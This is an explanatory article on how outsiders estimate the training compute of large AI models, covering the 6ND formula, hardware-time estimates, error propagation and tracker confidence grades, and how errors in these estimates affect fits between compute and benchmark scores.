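# Measurement error in public estimates of AI training compute and its effect on compute–capability fits

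## What is a compute–capability fit, and where do its numbers come from?

A compute–capability fit is a statistical line that relates the computation used to train an AI model to the model's performance on tests. Researchers usually fit it to data from dozens of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the test scores are public, but outsiders often have to estimate the computation figures because the developers of the largest models keep them private.

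Forecasters extend these lines to predict what bigger models will do, and other researchers use them to estimate how much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more computation. Some laws also impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, on the premise that capability rises with computation.

### The basic quantities

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

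Those operations adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. A language model learns its parameters from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs a large public database of AI models, puts the model's training compute at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch defines training compute to include pretraining, the long first stage on bulk text, and fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes the model's behaviour, but not the experiments the developer ran along the way.

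Numbers of this size are easiest to handle on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each step is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. On that scale, 10²⁴ FLOP is 24 and 10²⁵ FLOP is 25. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers milestone systems from roughly 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 2022, an increase of about nineteen orders of magnitude.

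Capability usually means a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

Percentage scores are awkward to fit with a straight line because they stop at 100, so a model at 90% cannot gain another twenty points. Researchers usually convert the score to odds, the number of right answers per wrong answer, and take the natural logarithm. A score of 75% gives odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower scores have negative log-odds. Several studies had found an S-shaped relation between the logarithm of compute and benchmark error, and the log-odds transformation turns that curve into a straight line.

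### Five invented models

Here is the whole procedure on made-up data.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute | Benchmark score | Log-odds of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²² | 22 | 25% | −1.10 |
| B | 10²³ | 23 | 50% | 0.00 |
| C | 10²⁴ | 24 | 40% | −0.41 |
| D | 10²⁵ | 25 | 75% | 1.10 |
| E | 10²⁶ | 26 | 70% | 0.85 |

Put the third column on the horizontal axis and the last on the vertical. Ordinary regression then picks the line that makes the squared vertical gaps between points and line add up to as little as possible. For these five models the result is

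log-odds = 0.09 + 0.50 × (log₁₀ C − 24),

where C is training compute.

The slope is 0.50, so ten times as much compute adds 0.50 to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by about 1.65 and would raise a model's score from 50% to 62%. The scatter is the gap between the points and the line. For example, the line predicts 40% for model B, which scored 50%, and 52% for model C, which scored 40%.

The correlation, 0.87, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relation. Its square, R², is 0.76, so the line accounts for 76% of the variance in log-odds across the five models.

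In the table, model B beat model C with a tenth of the compute. B's developer may have had cleaner data or a better training method, which would make the gap a real difference in efficiency. Alternatively, the compute figures may be wrong. If the true figures for B and C were swapped, the slope would be 0.54 and R² would be 0.89. The table can't show which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity affects every fit that relies on uncertain compute figures.

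### Controlled experiments and pooled models

A laboratory can largely avoid the ambiguity by training a series of models itself, using the same method and changing only the scale. It knows the compute from its own records.

OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Its researchers trained smaller models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, they extended the curve to GPT-4's full compute, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. They also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate on most of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Those predictions were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted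 on the easiest group of problems. An error in the compute figure is unlikely to explain that difference.

Hardly anyone outside the large developers can afford to train such a series. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, come in families whose members differ in size, but a family typically has three to five models, too few to fit a reliable line. So researchers pool models that other people trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gave this approach its name, and its main dataset has 77 models from 21 families.

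Pooling has a cost, which is easiest to see in the equation. For a single family f, the relation is

log-odds = α_f + β_f log C.

The subscripts mean that each family has its own starting level α and its own slope β. Ruan and colleagues found a tight relation within families, with R² above 0.9 between log compute and a general capability score that they built from several benchmarks. But families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A single line through all the models has only one α and one β, so real differences between developers add to the scatter, along with any errors in the compute figures. These differences can also change the fitted slope, for instance if the developers with the most compute are also the most efficient.

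Ruan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using scores on standard benchmarks as a stand-in for scale, which lets them include GPT-4 without knowing its compute. This is sensible for predicting one test result from others, but estimating how much capability an extra order of magnitude of compute adds still requires the compute figure.

### Who supplies the figures

Some authors collect the numbers by hand. Ruan and colleagues, for example, searched papers and other public documents for parameter and token counts, and estimated compute as roughly six times their product. Most authors use figures from a tracker, an outside organisation or person that publishes them for many models.

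The most widely used tracker is Epoch AI's database, which began as a hand-made list. For their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 milestone systems, incorporating parts of three earlier public collections. Even then, the choice of models affected the estimated growth rate. A 2018 OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while the longer list gave a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the difference to OpenAI's small sample and its assumption of a single trend, since they saw two trends in the data.

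The database now covers more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI finds new ones through a weekly automated search and its own staff, and copies training compute from the developer's publication where it can. Otherwise, it estimates compute from the model's design and data, or from the hardware and the length of the training run. It gives each record a confidence label. In one count of 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) had a value for training compute and 64% had a parameter count.

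Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the collection focuses on models that were state of the art, heavily cited or widely used, and that some entries came from the institute's other research, including its work on algorithmic progress. The collection is therefore not a random sample, and a fit on these data describes the models that somebody had reason to record and whose training compute could be estimated from the available information.

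Another widely used source is the *Models Table* on the website LifeArchitect, which covers more than 800 language models. It has columns for parameters, tokens and several benchmark scores but none for FLOP, so users must calculate compute themselves. The site lists papers from MIT and Harvard among those that use the table.

The *Models Table* lists parameter counts even for closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect. It gives 3,000 billion parameters for each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and 5,000 billion for each of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. A round figure that stays the same across five releases looks more like a working guess than five separate findings, although the releases in each line may share an underlying model, in which case one number could be right for all of them. In a spreadsheet, such a figure has the same format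 as one that a developer published.

### The decline of disclosure

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 is a convenient marker for the change. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Even the charts of its successful scaling fit leave out the absolute numbers. They show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't tell how much compute any of the models took.

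Disclosure then improved for a while. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scorecard of what AI companies make public, several companies revealed their training FLOP for the first time, including the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, with 6 × 10²³ FLOP. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies and found that only two, IBM and the business-software firm Writer, disclosed the compute of their flagship model's final training run. AI21 Labs no longer did. OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the nine criteria on compute, which also cover areas such as hardware, training time and energy use.

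That index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall probably overstates how much companies changed their behaviour, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 criteria, made several others stricter, and added companies that the index had not scored before, including xAI, which came joint last. But the compute criteria stayed much the same, and AI21 Labs clearly withheld a number that it used to publish.

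The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), also shows that several of the most resource-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no public parameter count, dataset size or training duration. Outsiders use these figures to estimate training compute. Without them, a tracker must rely on weaker evidence, in some cases the model's own benchmark scores.

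Gaps in disclosure already distort simpler statistics. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because the leading laboratories no longer report them. In the same chapter, training compute is still rising. The two charts differ because Stanford HAI takes its compute data from Epoch AI, which estimates undisclosed figures. American models appear well ahead of Chinese ones in compute, but Stanford HAI says the comparison cannot be fully substantiated for recent years because the American developers have not reported their figures.

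Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that appear to have used the most compute, though they too had to rely on Epoch AI's estimates to identify those models. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. On a chart like the invented one, it would sit at the far right, beyond model E. Points at the ends of the range affect the slope most, and the compute figures at the high end are usually outsiders' estimates.

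## How is training compute estimated when the developer does not publish it?

An outsider can estimate training compute directly by calculating how much arithmetic the model's size and training data required, or how much the developer's chips did in the time they ran. Either method works well if the developer has published the necessary details. If not, trackers turn to leaked reports or remarks about cost.

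### Counting the operations

For most language models the count comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The factor of 6 is 2 times 3.

The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which the network takes in text and predicts the next token. Each parameter multiplies a number, and the result is added to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token.

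A backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to calculate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Each layer needs two calculations, one to adjust its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations, compared with 2N for the forward pass, for a total of 6N.

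Llama 2 70B's training compute can be estimated as six times its 70 billion parameters times its 2 trillion training tokens. This gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the figure of about 8 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's database.

D is easy to get wrong because it counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should measure compute under the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the training compute is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give an estimate that is too low by a factor of 164.

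For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the others do no arithmetic for that token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 15. Even a reliable leak of a closed model's total parameter count can therefore leave its training compute highly uncertain.

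A language model starts by looking up each token in a table of parameters, which requires no multiplication, so 6ND overcounts the compute for those parameters. The table is a tiny part of a large model but can be a big part of a small one. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, includes a layer-by-layer count for the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Multiplying by 3, by 25,000 tokens per training step and by 300,000 steps gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model has about 210 million parameters, so 6ND would give roughly 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about a third too high, mostly because lookup tables hold 62 million of the parameters.

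The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the others in the text. These comparisons cost more per token as the text gets longer, though the number of parameters stays the same. In a standard transformer with n layers, each d units wide, N is about 12nd², so the forward pass takes about 24nd² operations per token. On a text of T tokens, attention adds about 2nTd. Its relative cost is

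2nTd ÷ 24nd² = T ÷ 12d.

6ND is a good approximation when each text is much shorter, in tokens, than twelve times the network's width. In a network 16,000 units wide, the compute is about 4% higher than 6ND for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 68% higher for texts of 131,000 tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token), mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, estimates the model's compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed calculation that allows for text length. The difference of 6% to 7% is small enough to ignore for most purposes. A model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

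The European Commission's condition for ignoring attention uses the number of parameters instead of the model's width, which looks like a mistake. A billion-parameter model would meet that condition even on a text of several hundred million tokens.

### Timing the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often report only the number of chips multiplied by the training time, in chip-days or chip-hours. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because some calculations can't start until others have finished.

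Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020, as its worked example. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of time on V100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The estimate is

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

OpenAI supplied only the type of chip and the 2,500 chip-days of training. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format because a major company trained the model in 2020, then looked up the chip's peak speed in that format. It also assumed 30% utilisation, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Assuming 50% would raise the estimate to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

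A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on a single V100, so the chip-time is known. But its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and Epoch AI notes that these details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Estimates of utilisation vary. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study of Chinese developers, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed only 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assumed the chips were H800s, which have the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips.

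Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Generating those attempts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% for this stage in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, so even their own estimate isn't firm. If a developer divides its chip-time equally between pretraining at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%, the true average is 25%, and an estimator who applied 40% throughout would overstate total compute by 60%.

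The hardware estimate also depends on which operations the utilisation figure includes. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates everything, the chips perform about 8ND operations for a run where the formula gives 6ND. The European Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. A utilisation figure that includes it would make the hardware estimate up to a third higher than the operation count, even if neither contains a mistake.

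If the developer has revealed only the cost of the run, an estimator can divide it by the hourly price of one chip to get the number of chip-hours. At $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100 hours, or about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, with one cloud provider's prices. It also estimated a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on a remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". That phrase is vague, and chip prices are also uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

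Epoch AI prefers counting operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulators. A regulator can ask the developer for its actual utilisation. Hardware records also work for any training technique and reveal less about the model's design and data.

### Two estimates of the same model

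Llama 3.1 405B allows a comparison of the operation-count and hardware methods. The operation count is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which for 405 billion parameters corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues report that Meta used 16,384 H100s. Each has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so the cluster's peak speed was 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Suppose an outsider knew this much but not how long Meta trained or what utilisation it achieved. Large recent runs usually last two to four months, so a reasonable guess is 60 to 120 days, with utilisation between 30% and 50%. The geometric means of these ranges, 85 days and 39%, give 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than the operation count. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would need 68 days to reach the operation count of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also plausible.

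This is reassuring but not a very demanding test. The shortest run at the lowest utilisation gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the longest at the highest gives 8.4 × 10²⁵, so the operation count could have been quite wrong and still fallen within the range. Using the actual duration and utilisation would make the test much stricter.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They cite an earlier comparison in which the methods typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses.

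I would expect larger gaps for secretive developers,

 since the 23 models are the ones with good inputs. Agreement between the methods doesn't prove that both are right, either. If an estimator leaves the same stage of training out of both calculations, they can match and still be too low.

### How the errors combine

The hardware method multiplies its inputs, so on a logarithmic scale it adds them:

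log C = log(chips) + log(time) + log(peak speed) + log(utilisation)

If the errors in the inputs are independent, their variances add as well. Writing σ for the standard deviation of each error on the log scale,

σ²(C) = σ²(chips) + σ²(time) + σ²(peak speed) + σ²(utilisation).

OpenAI disclosed none of these inputs for GPT-4, for example. Erben and colleagues cite a report that it trained on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. We assume that the reported chip count is right to within a factor of 1.25, the run lasted 60 to 120 days, and utilisation was between 30% and 50%. We treat each range as a 90% interval with a bell-shaped error on the log scale, and the peak speed as known.

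| Input | Range | Middle | Half-width, in orders of magnitude | Half-width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000–31,250 | 25,000 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 21% |
| Time | 60–120 days | 85 days | 0.151 | 0.023 | 51% |
| Utilisation | 30–50% | 39% | 0.111 | 0.012 | 28% |
| Training compute | 1.3–3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.211 | 0.044 | 100% |

Each half-width is the same multiple of its standard deviation, so the squared half-widths add as the variances do. The combined half-width of 0.211 corresponds to a factor of 1.62 in either direction. The middle value matches Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also based on hardware and training time. The match is partly luck, because the ranges used here for time and utilisation are generic.

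The duration contributes about half the variance in the estimate, more than any other input. Knowing it exactly would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 1.62 to 1.40, while knowing the exact number of chips would reduce it only to 1.54. The largest error matters so much because variance depends on the square of the half-width, so an input with twice the half-width of another contributes four times the variance. If the duration were known, utilisation would be the largest remaining source of uncertainty. For a run that consisted mostly of reinforcement learning, where utilisation could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, it would be the largest source even if the duration were unknown.

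Multiplying all the lowest values together, or all the highest, would give a wider range, a factor of 2.3 each way. But the true compute would be at either end of that range only if all three inputs were at the same extreme, which is unlikely if their errors are independent.

The errors may not be independent. Hardware failures, for example, make a run longer and lower its average utilisation, so an estimator who underestimates the failures will guess too short a time and too high a utilisation, and the two errors will partly cancel. A correlation of ρ between two errors adds 2ρσ₁σ₂ to the variance. In the GPT-4 example, a correlation of −0.5 between the time and utilisation errors lowers the overall factor to 1.47, and a correlation of +0.5 raises it to 1.77.

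Estimates for different models can also share an error. Denain and Wu handled their uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, they drew one utilisation value for each type of training and applied it to all the models, because they reasoned that utilisation depends largely on the conditions of the period. If a shared value like this is too high, every estimate that uses it is too high, and averaging over more models won't remove the error.

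The same arithmetic applies to 6ND. If an outsider can guess a closed model's active parameters and training tokens only to within a factor of three each, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 4.7. For such a model, a decent report about the cluster may give a better estimate than the operation count, even though the count is more accurate when the developer publishes the inputs.

### What belongs in the total

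Estimators also disagree about which computation to count toward a model's training, so two careful people can reach different totals from the same complete records.

Synthetic data and distillation cause much of the difficulty in estimating training compute. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model generated. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. Both techniques move some of the computation outside the final model's training run.

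| Computation | Epoch AI | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining | Has a separate column for fine-tuning | Count it | Counts it |
| Generating private synthetic data | Gives no rule in its guide | Leave it out if other models could reuse the data | Counts it, including rejected samples |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Gives no rule in its guide | Leave it out | Leaves it out |
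| Failed experiments | Leaves them out | Leave them out | Leaves them out |
| Different number formats | Makes no adjustment | Make no adjustment | Makes no adjustment |

Epoch AI's general definition of training compute includes fine-tuning, but its database also has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, so it is somewhat unclear whether the main figure for a given model includes it. This ambiguity hardly mattered when training after pretraining added little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that training after pretraining took about 20% of the total.

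One rule is to count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning includes both kinds of computation, because the model generates attempts and then updates its parameters by learning from them. For example, AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

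Reusable synthetic data fails the test for counting toward training compute. Erben and colleagues compare it to text written by people, because a developer can use it to train any number of models, and an auditor who finds it in a dataset may not be able to tell that a model wrote it, let alone which one. They concede that the AI Act suggests otherwise, since recital 111, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

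The European Commission followed the recital. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore lower a model's official training compute by publishing its synthetic dataset, without changing the model.

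The choice of rule can easily affect the total more than measurement error does. Suppose a generator with 400 billion active parameters writes data for a model with 40 billion. The generator uses one forward pass, or 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, to write a token, and training the smaller model on that token takes 2.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token it keeps takes 8 × 10¹² FLOP to produce. If a tenth of the training tokens come from this process, the Commission's total is 4.3 times the total under the rule that Erben and colleagues propose. An outsider who used 6ND would get the smaller figure without deciding how to count synthetic data, because the formula covers only the smaller model's own training.

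The shared decision to leave out failed experiments matters even more. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which cover slightly later periods, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments probably perform fewer operations per dollar because they use chips less efficiently. Still, a total that included all experiments could be several times larger.

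Under all the rules, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model performs only slightly better than a 16-bit one. They make an exception for experimental networks that store each parameter in about one bit, suggesting that 6ND could shrink to as little as 0.16ND. But they derive the 0.16 from the energy the operations use, so it is not really a count of operations.

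### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, illustrates several of these problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how GPT-5 could have needed less training compute even though it was newer and better. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI probably applied them to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because applying them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too much time and experimentation.

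The article ranks the two models but gives no total for GPT-5. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that pretraining took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that an outsider could say only that reinforcement learning took between 10% and 200% as much. The total would then be anywhere from about 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and any uncertainty about parameters and tokens would widen that range.

Synthetic data could raise the figure again. Epoch AI considers it plausible that a larger model could generate training data for a smaller one, and leaves open whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger one. The ranking also depends on which compute is counted, and Epoch AI compares only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 probably took more compute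 to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

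## How do trackers put error bars on their estimates, and how far can they be trusted?

Epoch AI labels each record in its database with a confidence grade that stands for a range of error. The *Models Table* has a column for notes but none for confidence, so its users must decide for themselves how much to trust each number.

### The three grades

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, and defines each grade as a 90% interval. In about nine records out of ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a Confident estimate, a factor of 10 of a Likely one, or a factor of about 31 of a Speculative one.

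Working out what these errors do to a fitted line requires a standard deviation for each grade. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution on the base-10 logarithmic scale. Then 90% of them lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, and a grade that allows a factor of k has

σ = log₁₀ k ÷ 1.645.

For Confident, log₁₀ 3 is 0.477, which gives a σ of 0.29.

| Grade | Factor either way | σ, in orders of magnitude | Interval around a recorded 10²⁵ FLOP | Share of estimates within a factor of 2 |
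|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.29 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 70% |
| Likely | 10 | 0.61 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 38% |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.91 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 26% |

The normal distribution is an assumption made for convenience, since Epoch AI specifies only the interval and not how errors are distributed inside or outside it. Some mistakes, such as counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones, are uncommon but can multiply an estimate by ten or more. Extreme errors are therefore probably more common than a normal distribution predicts.

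A record is Confident if the developer reported the values directly, or reported enough for Epoch AI to calculate them without assumptions. Guessing the utilisation doesn't lower the grade, because an estimator who picks the middle of the usual 30% to 50% range can be wrong by a factor of only 1.3. Further ambiguity can make a record Likely, as with MedBERT, whose number format wasn't reported. Records are usually Speculative if the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for things the developer never reported, such as the hardware and the length of the training run.

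Epoch AI gives each record a single grade, which describes whichever is most uncertain of training compute, parameters and dataset size. If a developer publishes its compute but Epoch AI has to guess the parameter count, the record could be Speculative even though the compute figure is exact. Empty fields don't count, so deleting an uncertain parameter guess could improve the grade without any change to the compute. The grade is therefore an upper limit on the compute error that Epoch AI had in mind, and using a σ of 0.91 for every Speculative record would overstate the uncertainty in compute.

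Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, recorded at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with an interval from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The bottom of that range is less than the compute of Llama 2 70B, and the top is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which came out two years after GPT-4. The available evidence seems to support a narrower range. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 30% to 50% utilisation, this gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

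But that narrow range assumes the leak is true. The grade also has to reflect the chance that it is wrong, which nobody outside OpenAI can easily estimate.

### The evidence behind the largest figures

Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An edition from around mid-2025 has 33. To find candidates, it reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware and searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as weaker models known to exceed the threshold. Some models are therefore on the list partly because they perform well.

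This list labels its entries High-precision, Low-precision or Speculative. These labels don't match the three grades and have no intervals attached. For instance, the list labels GPT-4 Low-precision, although GPT-4 is the standard example of Speculative in Epoch AI's guide. The list has 9 High-precision entries, 14 Low-precision and 10 Speculative. Eight of the Speculative entries have no compute figure, which leaves 25 numerical estimates.

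| Model | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | The developer published the total |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameters and dataset size, with training still under way |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, available hardware, and statements from xAI and Elon Musk |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Hardware and duration |
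| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | The developer's remark that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Some hardware details, combined with benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | A remark about cost, giving 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| o3 | None | Speculative | OpenAI's resources, and the model it was probably built on |

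Inflection-2 is the only entry for which Epoch AI cites a total that the developer published. "High-precision" can also mean that an outsider multiplied two published numbers or pieced the estimate together from public statements by a company and its owner. The figure for Llama 4 Behemoth is preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

The stated range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a factor of three either way. That is as narrow as the range for estimates graded Confident, even though this estimate is labelled Low-precision and is based on a vague remark about money.

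The reasoning behind the Claude Opus 4 estimate is much looser. Epoch AI starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model that probably used about as much compute as GPT-4. It supposes that Anthropic may have scaled this model up to make Claude Sonnet 4, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. From this it derives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range's logarithmic midpoint is 1.0 × 10²⁶, but the recorded value is 50% higher. Epoch AI adds that Opus 4 could be on the same scale as "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, but this does little to narrow the estimate because its own figures for those two models differ by a factor of seven.

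Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't confidently rule out that they exceed it. For some, the estimate's interval includes 10²⁵ FLOP. For others, Epoch AI has no estimate and suspects a large training run only because of the model's leaderboard position and the developer's resources.

### Three figures for GPT-4.5

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size when it released the model in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's list puts its training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use an MIT dataset that puts it at 10²⁷·⁶, or about 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 62 times as much, so even a Speculative interval around Epoch AI's figure would not include it.

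Mertens and colleagues calculated compute with 6ND. The only source they knew of for the parameter and token counts of large proprietary models was the estimates in the *Models Table*, which they used for 16 models. They acknowledged that these estimates are very uncertain and repeated their analysis without those models.

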